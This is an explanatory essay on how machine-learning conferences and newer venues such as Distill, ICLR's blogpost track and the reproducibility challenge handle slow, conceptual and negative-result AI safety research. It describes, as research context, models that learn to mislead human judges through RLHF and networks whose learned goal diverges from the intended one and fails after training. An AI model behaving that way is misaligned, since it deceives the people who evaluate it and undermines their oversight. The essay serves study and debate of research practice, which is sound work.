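# Publication reforms for slow, conceptual and negative-result work in machine learning

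## How machine-learning papers are published, and which work fits badly

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data. Its researchers publish mainly at three annual conferences: the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Sokolov and Kogan (2026) report in *NeurIPS 2026* that there were 7,896 main-track papers at NeurIPS that year, 6,352 at ICML and 5,355 at ICLR.

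Most machine-learning papers report finished work with a positive, measurable result. Since about 2017, researchers have set up venues with other rules, including reviewed blog posts, reproduction challenges, workshops for negative results, a journal without deadlines, and tracks for position papers, which argue for a view about what people should do or believe. In 2026 they added a journal for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. These venues may have made room for slow and argumentative research on AI safety, or they may mostly have given ordinary papers another outlet. Judging which is true requires knowing how the ordinary publication route affects such research.

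### From deadline to decision

For the 2026 cycle of NeurIPS, the example used here, authors registered an abstract by 4 May and uploaded the full paper by 6 May. NeurIPS (2026) allows main-track papers nine pages of main text, not counting references and technical appendices. Review is double-blind, meaning that reviewers do not see who wrote the paper and authors never learn who reviewed it. The chairs can desk-reject a paper (reject it before any reviewer reads it) if it breaks the rules on format or anonymity.

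Each surviving paper goes to several volunteer reviewers and to an area chair, the researcher who recruits those reviewers, runs their discussion and recommends a decision. Reviewers grade the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and give an overall score from 1 to 6. Authors saw their reviews on 22 July and had five days to write a first reply of up to 10,000 characters per review. They could not revise the paper. Reviewers then discussed the paper with the authors for a week, and for another week without them. The area chair agreed on a decision with a senior area chair, and the programme chairs, who run the selection, made the final decision. Authors were told the result on 24 September, twenty weeks after the deadline.

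NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025 and accepted 5,290 (24.52%), according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). It had 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs, so each area chair handled about 13 papers on average. Submissions had more than doubled since 2020, and the chairs concede that this growth has made the process noisier. They had to appoint many first-time area chairs, and some new topics have few qualified reviewers. Some reviewers also raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair. ICLR (2026) was similar in size, with 18,054 reviewers and 5,355 acceptances from 19,525 valid submissions.

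In most sciences, the journal article is the publication that counts, and a conference talk is a step towards it. In machine learning, the conference paper counts most. Conferences commit to a decision date, which traditional journals rarely do, and they have a ready supply of reviewers because many of the people who submit papers also review them. They also let authors meet their readers in person. The preference for conferences probably now sustains itself, since authors send their best work where employers already look. NeurIPS (2026) gave 88 papers from three journals a place at its December meeting to get them "increased visibility", which is one sign that conferences rank above journals. Of these papers, 64 came from Transactions on Machine Learning Research, a journal that judges whether a paper's claims are correct, not how important they are.

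All three conferences are archival venues, so the published paper is the permanent version of record and its authors cannot publish the same work elsewhere. NeurIPS also forbids authors from submitting a paper to another archival venue while NeurIPS is reviewing it. Workshops, the small meetings attached to a conference, are mostly non-archival. Authors can present unfinished work there and publish it at an archival venue later, but a workshop paper does little for a career.

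A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly, usually on the server arXiv, before or without peer review. NeurIPS and ICLR both allow this during review, so a result has a public date and colleagues can read it months before any decision. Employers and funders still count acceptances rather than preprints. Since 2025, arXiv's computer-science section has taken position papers only after peer review elsewhere.

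### Slow, conceptual and negative work

Slow work is at a disadvantage at the deadline, and again when reviewers compare it with what others have done. In its 2026 guidelines, NeurIPS asks reviewers whether a submission is "a complete piece of work or work in progress", so there is little to gain from submitting a project that is half done in May. Splitting the project into several papers is also risky, because the conference may reject two papers if publishing one would make the other too incremental.

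The rule on competing papers is hard on long projects. For the May 2026 deadline, NeurIPS told reviewers not to reject a submission for resembling work that appeared online after 1 March, but anything earlier, including preprints, could count as prior work. Under that rule, a four-month project risks being preempted for two months and a two-year project for about twenty-two. If a rival posts a partial answer during that time, the longer project can lose much of its claim to novelty.

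Conference chairs know they are getting too little slow work. In its 2027 call for papers, ICLR tells experienced authors that "what we want most is your slow science", and asks them not to send the kind of project they can now finish in half the time. The conference still kept its yearly schedule, with a deadline one year and one day after the previous one.

Conceptual papers, which contribute a distinction, a definition or a line of reasoning, fit badly with the criteria reviewers use to score submissions. At NeurIPS, the top overall score calls for "exceptionally strong evaluation" and the next one down for good-to-excellent evaluation, while "limited evaluation" is the standard example of a reason to hesitate. Evaluation here nearly always means experiments. The guidelines tell reviewers not to penalise a theory paper for having no experiments, but they don't extend this protection to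 an argument with neither a theorem nor an experiment.

NeurIPS partly addressed this in 2026 by asking authors to label each main-track paper with a contribution type. One type, Concept & Feasibility, is for ideas too large for a single paper to validate. Reviewers may accept conceptual arguments as part of the support, but they hold these papers to a high standard of significance and originality. NeurIPS (2026) gives two examples, capsule networks (a new neural-network architecture) and stochastic variational inference (an algorithm for fitting statistical models to large datasets). Both are methods, and both papers include experiments. NeurIPS directs purely conceptual work to its position-paper track, giving as an example a paper which argues that ordinary probabilistic modelling is enough for causal inference. ICML similarly reserves its main track for "original research and novel results"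 and sends arguments about what the field should do to a separate track.

Anyone submitting a conceptual paper has to guess which track and type suit it. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* rules out changing either after submission, so a wrong guess can delay the paper by a whole cycle.

The area chair is best placed to rescue such a paper. NeurIPS asks its area chairs to counter bias in the reviews, and admits that unfashionable subjects "should be treated fairly but often aren't". It also reminds them that not every paper needs extensive computation. But an area chair who wants to overrule unanimous reviewers must write a justification as thorough as a full review, while handling a dozen other papers. In 2025, authors asked to be allowed to answer objections that area chairs had raised on their own, but the programme chairs replied that this would add weeks and derail conference planning.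 A chance to reply matters more for a paper that depends on its reasoning than for one with a table of results.

A negative result is a finding that a method, hypothesis or earlier claim does not hold as expected. More negative results are probably lost before submission than at any later stage, because researchers see that an experiment has failed and move on without writing it up. Those who do write it up must then satisfy the criteria for significance and originality. In 2026 NeurIPS also made Negative Results a contribution type, but the result must contradict a popular understanding and come with a deeper analysis of why it occurred. Authors do not have to offer a remedy.

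The conference's two model papers are among the best-known of their decade, which shows how high that bar is. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a risk score cannot in general satisfy several reasonable definitions of fairness at once. Zhang and colleagues showed that the standard explanations of why trained models cope with new data fail for deep neural networks. A researcher who has spent six months learning that a plausible training method does not work has no comparable result to offer, although the finding could save other groups the same six months.

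There is still a decent case for requiring an explanation of negative results. Experiments can fail because of a bug or a badly chosen setting, and a reviewer can seldom tell from a nine-page paper whether the method or the experiment was at fault. An explanation is one way to distinguish the two, but requiring one also excludes sound negative results that nobody can yet explain.

### A two-year project and its deadlines

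Suppose a doctoral student starts on a theoretical problem on 1 January 2025 and completes the proof on 31 December 2026, with nothing worth submitting in between. Six submission deadlines pass in that time, fourteen to twenty weeks apart: ICML on 30 January, NeurIPS on 15 May and ICLR on 24 September in 2025, then ICML on 28 January, NeurIPS on 6 May and ICLR on 25 September in 2026.

The first usable deadline is ICML's, on 22 January 2027, and decisions are due on 3 May, twenty-eight months after the work began. If ICML rejects the paper, the student has to either revise and resubmit it within days to the next NeurIPS, if that conference keeps its early-May deadline, or wait for ICLR in the autumn.

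A colleague who finishes a smaller project every four months can submit a paper on each of the six dates. If each paper has the average NeurIPS acceptance chance of 24.52%, and the outcomes are independent, the colleague can expect one or two acceptances and has about an 82% chance of at least one. The student has no acceptances at the end of 2026 and then submits one paper. This comparison is crude, since a good two-year paper should have better than average odds. Still, that paper would need about an 82% chance of acceptance, more than three times the average, to match the colleague's chance of at least one, and the acceptance would come later. The pressure to submit on the six dates comes from people who compare the two publication lists, not from any rule.

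### The safety research that fits badly

Plenty of AI safety research suits the conferences well. ICLR lists safety among its subjects, and a paper that measures how often current models obey harmful requests, or proposes a training method to reduce that rate, has experiments and quantitative results. Two overlapping kinds of research fit badly. Long-horizon work takes years to produce a publishable result or concerns AI systems that do not yet exist. Argument-driven work mainly contributes a concept, a distinction or a chain of reasoning rather than an experiment or a method.

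*Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, is an example of long-horizon research. It deals with how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove, which matters for predicting how an advanced AI system would reason about its own computations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, put the problem on its research agenda at the end of 2014. The answer came out in September 2016 as a technical report of more than a hundred pages, and a shortened version later went to a small conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge.

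The standard example of argument-driven work is *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues. They pointed out that training could produce a network which itself searches for ways to reach some goal, and that this goal might differ from the one the developers had trained for. Such a network could perform well throughout training and go wrong afterwards. The paper has no experiments, because nobody had yet knowingly built the kind of system it describes. It gave the field terms for distinguishing the two goals. Hubinger and his colleagues posted it as a preprint and, in parts, on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish and criticise one another's work.

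Typical outlets are preprints, the technical reports of research organisations, and the Forum. They are fast and have no page limits, and a few pieces get closer scrutiny than most conference papers. But most posts receive no expert review. Universities regard forum comments as informal, so experts get no academic credit for writing them. Newcomers and funders cannot easily tell which pieces have survived serious criticism.

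### Four tests for a reform

There are four separate tests of whether a new venue has made room for this research, and a venue can do well on one and badly on another.

Admission concerns whether the rules allow a paper whose contribution is an argument, a negative result, or a partial answer to a question that takes a long time to answer. It depends on the reviewers as well as the wording of the call for papers, because reviewers who apply their usual standards can reject the work that the call invites.

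Rolling review, which lets authors submit at any time or in frequent cycles, removes most of the pressure to shape work around a deadline. But deadlines also make authors finish papers and reviewers respond, so a journal without them has to find other ways to do both.

Credit means that a publication counts when universities hire and funders give grants. Credit is hard to observe directly, but archival status and a place on the programme of one of the large conferences are some evidence of it.

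Origination, or whether a venue leads to work that would not otherwise exist, is the hardest to establish. The paper counts that organisers like to report cannot settle it, because a new venue can fill up with papers that NeurIPS or ICML rejected or that would otherwise have gone to those conferences. Better evidence would be authors who took up a problem because the venue existed, or a type of paper that hardly anyone wrote before.

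The Alignment Forum does well on admission and time, and quite plausibly on origination, since researchers have written a good deal for it that had no other venue, but it does badly on credit. The contribution types that NeurIPS introduced in 2026 have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A negative result accepted there is a full main-track paper, so credit is assured. NeurIPS does admit such work, but narrowly, and the deadline was 6 May, as for all other submissions. We can't judge origination from the labels alone, because an author who selects Negative Results may have had the paper ready under another name.

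## Reviewed explanations and critiques: Distill and the ICLR blogpost track

Distill, the earliest of the new venues, was an online journal for clear and often interactive articles about machine learning. At its launch in March 2017, Michael Nielsen (2017) wrote in *Distill* that the ideal article mixes explanation, code, data and graphics that let readers work directly with a model. Its co-editor Chris Olah gave up his personal blog for it. Olah (2017) counted more than two million reads of the blog's articles, some of which university courses used as standard references.

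Distill accepted new research, explanations and reviews of existing work, and occasionally essays on policy or on science itself, with no word limit. According to *Publishing in the Distill Research Journal*, reviewers judged whether an article advanced the field's discussion, how well it communicated, and whether its headline claims matched its results. A new perspective on known results could meet the first criterion, so an article did not need a new method or a better score. An editor took one to four weeks to decide whether a submission suited the journal, and peer review then took one to three months. Distill published the reviews with the article, and readers could still raise objections after publication. If an author ignored a serious objection, Distill could display it in the article's margin.

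Distill was archival because its editors wanted academics to treat it as a real journal. In principle it did well on both admission and time, but the editors warned authors that writing and illustrating an article often took 100 hours or more. *Distill Update 2018* counted only 12 papers after a little over a year, though they averaged 23 citations.

### The Circuits thread

Distill's main contribution to AI safety was in interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained neural network performs. Safety researchers want to know this because a network's behaviour in tests may not reveal what it would do elsewhere. The Circuits thread, a series of linked articles, opened in March 2020 with *Zoom In*, in which Olah and colleagues argued that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in a network by studying the connections between its neurons. They presented this as a set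 of speculative claims with worked examples.

*Curve Circuits* (2021) examined how neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, detect curves. It worked out an explanation from the connections between neurons, then tested it by building an artificial version with connections set by hand instead of trained. The handmade neurons responded much like the originals across a range of curve sizes and orientations. This is better evidence than a plausible interpretation of a diagram, because a badly mistaken account of the algorithm would probably have produced a detector that failed.

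The thread was also an experiment in reviewing. Distill published short articles alongside critical comments from experts. Anyone could suggest an article in an open chat channel, earlier authors decided whether to include it, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements. This suited a research programme that produced results in pieces over a long period, a way of working that conference deadlines discourage. But it also let the proponents of an approach choose who joined them, and a sceptic could fairly call that weaker scrutiny than outside review.

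### Why Distill stopped

The editors suspended Distill on 2 July 2021, initially for a year, and it never reopened. Burnout was one of the reasons they gave in *Distill Hiatus* (2021), but several of their other reasons would have applied even with a paid staff.

Some of the trouble came from the format. An interactive article requires both scientific and design skills, and few people have both. The editors came to think that this shortage limited the number of articles more than the lack of a venue did. The people keenest to write such articles were often the editors. Critics saw a journal promoting its own staff, so the editors held back several of their own articles.

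Running Distill as a journal caused other conflicts. Editors coached authors and then had to accept or reject their submissions. Some editors contributed so much that authors offered them co-authorship, but accepting would have compromised their impartiality.

The editors had also founded Distill on the theory that a peer-reviewed journal would win academic credit for unusual work, but after four years they no longer believed this. They thought open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and that publication in a journal did not persuade conservative ones. They offered no hiring data, so this is an informed impression.

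Reliance on volunteer labour was a separate problem. Editors often spent 50 hours or more improving an early article, on top of their regular jobs. They ended their mentoring policy in 2018, but three years later each article still took significant work and reviews had become slow. Paid editors could have eased the workload and delays, but they would still have had to both coach authors and judge their submissions, and interactive articles would have taken authors just as much work to write.

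The editors concluded that researchers should publish most such work themselves. Soon afterwards, in December 2021, Olah and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic began publishing a successor to the Circuits thread on their own website. Self-publishing is easier for a well-known group than for an unknown student, who may need a journal's name to get an article read.

### The rules of the ICLR blogpost track

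ICLR started its blogpost track in 2022 for articles that take much less work than Distill's. In its 2026 call for blog posts, ICLR names Distill's 100 hours as the standard to avoid and asks for ideas and clear writing instead of elaborate graphics. It argues that competition for conference places gives researchers a reason to oversell their results. Blogs are a good place to discuss a paper's limitations, but the people with time to keep a blog are mostly established researchers and those at large companies.

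In 2024, ICLR still required each post to discuss work that had recently appeared at a leading conference. For 2025, it widened the call to include new interpretations of known ideas, discussions of issues such as reproducibility, analyses of social effects, and "cool research ideas that you tried but did not work out". In 2026, it kept these categories and excluded "politically motivated" posts without defining the term.

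Anyone may write about anyone's work in the ICLR blogpost track, but writers must declare a conflict of interest, whether friendly or hostile, if they collaborated with the paper's authors in the past three years or work at the same institution. When they declare one, reviewers check that the post is critical and objective enough. Writers also may not use a post to advertise their own past publications or their lab's. This limits a track meant for explanations, since the person best able to explain a method is often its inventor.

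The call sets no length limit, and by the website's estimates the 2026 posts take 12 to 84 minutes to read. Authors submit their text through GitHub, a site for sharing code, which automatically builds a public web page for the reviewers. ICLR acknowledges that the file history may reveal who wrote a post, and asks reviewers not to look at that history.

In its 2025 guidelines, ICLR asks reviewers whether a post adds significant value to the papers it cites and whether its arguments are accurate, convincing and clear. A post that isn't about a particular paper should discuss a relevant topic from a new perspective. These criteria do not require experiments, so a purely conceptual post has a better chance of acceptance than it would under the NeurIPS scoring scale.

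The track has a yearly deadline, which for the 2026 edition was 7 December 2025, with decisions eleven weeks later. The call does not specify whether posts are archival, but the track has accepted posts that were already public elsewhere.

The track has grown but is still very small compared with the conference. ICLR (2024) reports that it accepted 20 of more than 60 submissions in its first year and 22 posts in 2024. In 2025 it accepted 48 of 96, according to ICLR's *Announcing Accepted Blogposts*. ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 58 blogpost posters, about one for every 92 accepted papers. In July 2026, the announcements on ICLR's 2027 website covered only the call for papers. It was too early to tell whether the track would continue, because the previous year's blogpost deadline was in December.

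### Rebuilding a known method

*The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and von Werra, 2024), one of the three posts that ICLR highlighted in 2024, reconstructs a well-known training method from its original code. Developers use this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots such as ChatGPT. People compare a language model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. An algorithm, in this case proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its outputs more highly. Huang, Liu and von Werra set out to reproduce results that OpenAI had published in 2019.

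The post first appeared in October 2023 on the blog of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By then OpenAI's code was barely usable, because part of the dataset was corrupt or lost and the program ran on only one type of machine, which only Amazon rented out. The authors got it running, recorded its outputs and rewards, and rewrote it in PyTorch, a newer software library than TensorFlow, which OpenAI had used.

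They found that the two libraries differ in Adam, the routine that updates a network's weights. In both libraries the update has the form

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\hat m_t\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t}+c_t}$$

where $\theta_t$ are the weights after step $t$, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\hat m_t$ is a running average of the gradient (the direction of change), $v_t$ is a running average of its square, and $\beta_2$ sets how slowly that second average changes. The small term $c_t$ prevents division by a number near zero. In TensorFlow it is a constant, $\varepsilon$. In PyTorch it is $\varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$, which starts much smaller and grows towards $\varepsilon$. With the usual $\beta_2$ of 0.999, PyTorch's term is about 3% of TensorFlow's at the first step. Where gradients are tiny, PyTorch therefore makes much larger early updates from the same nominal settings.

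| First two epochs of training | OpenAI's TensorFlow code | PyTorch's Adam | Adam rewritten to match TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's output distribution (approximate KL divergence) | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of probability changes large enough for PPO to clip | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest increase in the probability of a token (word fragment) | 1.23 times | 1.81 times | 1.25 times |

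The choice of routine had little effect on the small GPT-2 model's performance but disrupted the training of the larger GPT-2 XL. The authors' final code produced learning curves that closely matched OpenAI's.

This material would have been hard to publish as an ordinary paper, because it contains no new method and could at best reproduce OpenAI's old results. Its most useful finding, about a constant in a software library, would probably have gone in the appendix of a conference paper. The authors also reported that training was unstable on summarisation tasks and that they could not reproduce a behaviour OpenAI had described. One run took almost four days and, at $31 an hour, cost nearly $3,000. Huang returned to summarisation with other colleagues in a full paper, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which was the first open reproduction of how OpenAI's results changed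 with scale.

Huang, Dossa and colleagues (2022) had written a similar post, *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, for the track's first edition. They found that reported scores for OpenAI's own PPO code on the Atari game Breakout ranged from 114 to 409. Researchers who compared a new method with "PPO" could therefore have been using very different baselines.

### Criticising a published claim

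The 2026 edition includes a critique of a safety paper that ICLR had published a year earlier. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reported that standard RLHF can make a model better at convincing people it is right even when it is wrong, without the developers intending this. The critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), began as an attempt to build on that result.

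In one of the paper's tasks, a model receives a long story, picks one of two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. Chandna and colleagues reran the training and reproduced the published pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell. They also noticed that the trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time, so they inspected the code. It cut each story to 482 tokens, and when they had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no part of the story. Under these conditions, training could hardly teach the model to answer correctly, though it could still make its arguments sound more convincing.

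Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and prompted the model to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

One control shortened the stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text explains why the model learned so little, but it can't be the whole reason for the misleading behaviour, although the post at one point attributes that behaviour entirely to missing information. The newer model or the new prompt may also have mattered, but neither was tested separately.

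Chandna and colleagues acknowledge most of the other limits of their work. They retrained models in only one of the paper's three set-ups and did not repeat the experiment with human judges. Each run needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days. They accept that RLHF can encourage models to mislead people, and dispute only the paper's evidence for it. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human evaluators often lack full information too. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions this. Even if the design was deliberate, the result applies to a narrower set of cases than the paper's title suggests.

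A partial replication of one experiment would have been hard to publish at a main conference, where reviewers look for complete and original work. It is still valuable to anyone who planned to cite the original paper as evidence that ordinary training produces deception.

### Safety posts and academic credit

Other posts have challenged interpretability claims. A runner-up for best post in 2025 showed that geometric patterns researchers had linked to concepts in language models arise trivially in high-dimensional spaces. In 2026 Andy Arditi proposed that a simple copying rule could explain a result others had interpreted as a model building an internal map of a graph. Arditi found that disabling the parts of the model that carry out the rule reduced performance much more than disabling random parts.

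About seven of the 56 posts on ICLR's 2026 blogpost site concern safety or interpretability. Besides the two critiques, these include surveys of misaligned behaviour in current models and of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. The posts mostly explain, test or reinterpret recent results, and none resembles a multi-year theoretical project such as *Logical Induction*.

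The track accepts posts that only make an argument. Anna Rogers argues in a short 2026 post that language models owe their success to the scale of human data and not just to computing power, and Zhun Sun uses two thought experiments to discuss meaning and truth in large models. But several other posts present a new method with benchmark results, much as a conference paper would. None of the 56 abstracts describes a failed idea of the authors' own, although ICLR has invited such posts since 2025.

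ICLR's organisers admit that blog posts earn less recognition than papers. They try to remedy this with peer review, publication under the conference's name and a poster. Distill's editors had held a similar theory about how to earn recognition, but gave it up a year before the track began. The track has advantages over Distill because its posts take less work to write and authors can present them to a conference audience. Authors presented in separate "affinity" sessions in 2024 and 2025, and ICLR offered them places in the main poster session for 2026.

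Some institutions seem to count the posts as publications. The German Aerospace Center, for example, lists *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* in its publication archive as a contribution to ICLR 2022. It is unknown whether hiring committees give such an entry much weight.

The evidence that the track leads to new work is weaker. The RLHF reconstruction appeared on Hugging Face's blog months before the conference, and Chandna and colleagues posted their critique on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2025, six days before the track's deadline. Both would have existed without ICLR, but it gave them peer review and a place on its programme.

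## Reproducing published results: from a 2018 challenge to a NeurIPS track

The critique of the RLHF paper came from three researchers who had wanted to build on its result. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) instead recruits people to check published work. Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University, launched it in October 2017, starting with the papers submitted to ICLR 2018. In 2026 it became an official track of NeurIPS.

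### Students as inspectors

Pineau, Fried and colleagues (2017) issued the first call, *ICLR 2018 Reproducibility Challenge*, which asked each participant to choose an ICLR submission and act as "an inspector" of its experiments and conclusions. They aimed the challenge at graduate courses, where it could serve as the final project. ICLR suited these courses because its submissions are public during review and its timetable fits the autumn term. Students who posted their reports by 15 December could still influence the decision on the paper.

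The organisers asked which parts of a paper others could reproduce, and how much computing, time and correspondence with the authors this took. They did not want a pass or fail verdict. A student who could not afford to run the main experiment could test only the baseline, the simpler method that the paper claims to beat. This was still useful, since authors often tune a baseline less carefully than their own method.

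| Edition | Papers claimed by participants | Reports submitted | Reports published in ReScience C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | 123 | – | – |
| ICLR 2019 | 90 | 26 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 173 | 84 | 10 |
| 2020 | – | – | 23 |
| 2021 | – | 102 | 47 |
| 2022 | – | 74 | 45 |

A dash marks an unknown figure. The early numbers come from *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) and *ICLR Reproducibility Challenge 2019* (Pineau, Sinha and colleagues, 2019). From 2020 the challenge covered papers from several conferences. The share of reports published rose from 12% for NeurIPS 2019 to 61% in 2022. *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022* (Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues, 2023) attributes the rise mainly to better reports and methods. Most participants in 2022 were still students on courses.

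ReScience C, an open journal for replications across computational science, puts a "not" sign in the title of a failed replication. Only six of the 92 reports from the 2021 and 2022 editions have one. Other teams had studied the same paper in three of those six cases, and each time at least one of them published its report as a success. One of the disputed papers was about attacks that make a model less fair, and another was about guaranteeing fairness when the population changes. The teams may have tested different claims, but a single student report is weak evidence that a paper is wrong.

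Help from the original authors may explain some of the disagreement. In a 2019 study, Edward Raff tried to replicate 255 papers and succeeded with 63.5%. The rate was 85% when the authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. As Pineau and colleagues point out, authors who trust their results may be more willing to help, so the gap doesn't prove that help makes replication more likely.

The challenge probably does better at originating work than any other venue discussed so far. The University of Amsterdam built a course on trustworthy AI around it, and few of those students would otherwise have written up a replication for publication. Judging by their titles, about half of the 2022 reports are on fairness, bias or explaining what models do. Reports on alignment itself are much rarer, though one from 2021 reproduced *Value Alignment Verification*, which is about how to test whether an agent's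 goals match a person's.

### Why a bare re-run no longer suffices

In 2023 the organisers moved publication from ReScience C to Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), which has more prestige in the field. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), they wanted to reward researchers for serious effort on reproductions. They had also found that the most useful reports tested a paper's claims in new settings.

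TMLR labels these papers with a reproducibility certification. To qualify, a paper must add significant value "beyond simple verification", according to TMLR's *Accepted papers*. It can, for example, add baselines, extend a claim to new data or models, or examine a group of related papers together. A failure to reproduce counts as much as a confirmation if the authors document what they tried.

Asking for more than a re-run makes sense because running the original code again repeats any mistakes in it. But the rule also makes plain confirmations harder to publish, and these are valuable to anyone deciding whether to rely on a result. NeurIPS invites "rigorous confirmation of prior results" for its 2026 track but also requires the TMLR certification, so a careful study that only confirms a result may satisfy the call and still not qualify.

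*Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, by Dante Campregher and three colleagues, received the certification from TMLR (2025) and is a good example of what the extra work can find. It re-examines a claim about how language models handle conflicts between facts learned in training and statements in the prompt. If the prompt states that Google developed the iPhone and then repeats the sentence without its last word, the model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from training.

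In 2024, Francesco Ortu and colleagues traced this choice to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. They reported that some heads favour the true answer by suppressing the false one. In the small GPT-2 model, strengthening two of the 144 heads raised the share of true answers from about 4% to about 50%.

Campregher and colleagues compared this account with two other studies of the same behaviour. They agreed that certain heads promote true answers, but concluded that these heads suppress copying in general, whether the copied word is true or false, so the claim that they specifically target falsehoods failed. The heads' behaviour also varied with the subject of the prompt and was more specialised in larger models. This matters for safety because someone might try to make a model more truthful by strengthening these heads, which can also suppress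 correct facts. Simply rerunning the original experiments would probably have confirmed the numbers and missed this problem.

The number of papers with the certification is a poor measure of how many reproductions TMLR publishes. TMLR (2025) also gave it to *Nomic Embed*, which presents a new model for representing text, and TMLR (2026) gave it to a survey of datasets and benchmarks for robotics. Both papers may help other researchers reproduce work, but neither mainly tests someone else's claim.

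### From journal acceptance to Sydney

The challenge held its first in-person conference at Princeton University on 21 August 2025, with invited talks, oral presentations and posters (ML Reproducibility Challenge, *MLRC 2025*). Soumith Chintala, who founded the software library PyTorch, gave a talk titled "Reproducibility Is a Heroic Act: Not Efficient, Not Legal, Not Credited". The challenge moved to NeurIPS in 2026 partly to try to get reproducibility work more credit.

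The route to the 2026 track begins at TMLR, where authors submit a reproduction study at any time and go through the journal's normal review. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires TMLR to have accepted the paper, with at most minor revisions, between 20 June 2025 and 30 September 2026. (The announcement of the track applies the same dates to submission to the journal, which would exclude some papers that the call admits.)

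Authors still waiting for a decision could register their interest by 4 June 2026, a soft deadline meant to leave TMLR enough time. Authors with an accepted paper could nominate it until 30 September, and TMLR's editors could also nominate papers. The MLRC committee then did a light check that each paper suited the track, without reviewing it again, and chose which papers would get talks and which posters. Authors were due to hear by 7 October.

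Authors present their papers in Sydney, where NeurIPS opens on 6 December. The conference also has sites in Atlanta and Paris, but this track runs only in Sydney, so authors who cannot travel to Australia lose much of the benefit. The papers stay in TMLR's proceedings and do not become NeurIPS papers.

The official track is a smaller change for authors than its name suggests. NeurIPS had already shown MLRC papers as posters in 2022 and 2023 through its programme for journal articles, and in 2024 it gave a poster to a reproduction of a method for explaining graph models. In 2026 authors must choose between that programme and the new track, which adds a dedicated place on the conference programme and a chance of a talk. NeurIPS (2026) describes the arrangement as an experiment.

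The rule on which papers may be reproduced is more of a problem for safety research. The claims under test must have appeared at a leading conference or in a leading journal since 2025. The 2025 paper on RLHF and misleading answers qualifies, but OpenAI's 2019 results, which Huang and colleagues worked to reconstruct, are too old. Claims published only on an AI company's website or the Alignment Forum don't qualify, whatever their date.

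### The proposal for a refutations track

A paper's results can be fully reproducible even if its interpretation of them is wrong. For this reason, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR should each set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track, which would accept failed reproductions and challenges to a paper's assumptions, analysis or interpretation.

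Conference reviewers have only a few weeks, which is usually too short to find a deep flaw, and they sometimes approve or even honour flawed work. Once a paper is in the proceedings, the conferences have no routine way to attach a correction or make the authors withdraw it. Critics can write a blog post or argue on social media, but their reach there may matter more than their evidence, and authors can dismiss the criticism because no expert has reviewed it. Critics can also say nothing. One researcher found that a new training algorithm had beaten a badly tuned baseline, but shared this only on Twitter because they believed the field would not value a paper about it.

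Some critiques get into the main tracks, and a few have won awards. In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues re-evaluated well-known reinforcement learning algorithms and found that many were not the improvements their authors had claimed. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that such papers are harder to publish than they should be, since reviewers may not care about the work being criticized or may have ties to its authors. Even at TMLR, which invites reproductions, one author had to push back hard against indifferent reviewers. They admit that this evidence is mostly anecdotal.

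Their precedent is the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS created in 2021. Its founders had also argued that existing incentives were too weak and that the main track's criteria did not fit the work. The new track would likewise have its own criteria, with reviewers asking whether a critique is rigorous, deals with a central claim, helps later research and changes what the field believes about an influential paper. The conference would link each critique to the paper it criticises and let the original authors respond.

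In 2022, ICML gave an outstanding-paper award to a paper claiming that compressing a dataset into a few synthetic examples protects the privacy of the people in it. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues answered that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline and did worse than a standard technique. They also showed that one assumption in the privacy proof was stronger than its conclusion. In another case, neural networks trained to track their own position appeared to develop the same activity patterns as cells in the mammalian brain. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the patterns came from the researchers' design choices, not from the task.

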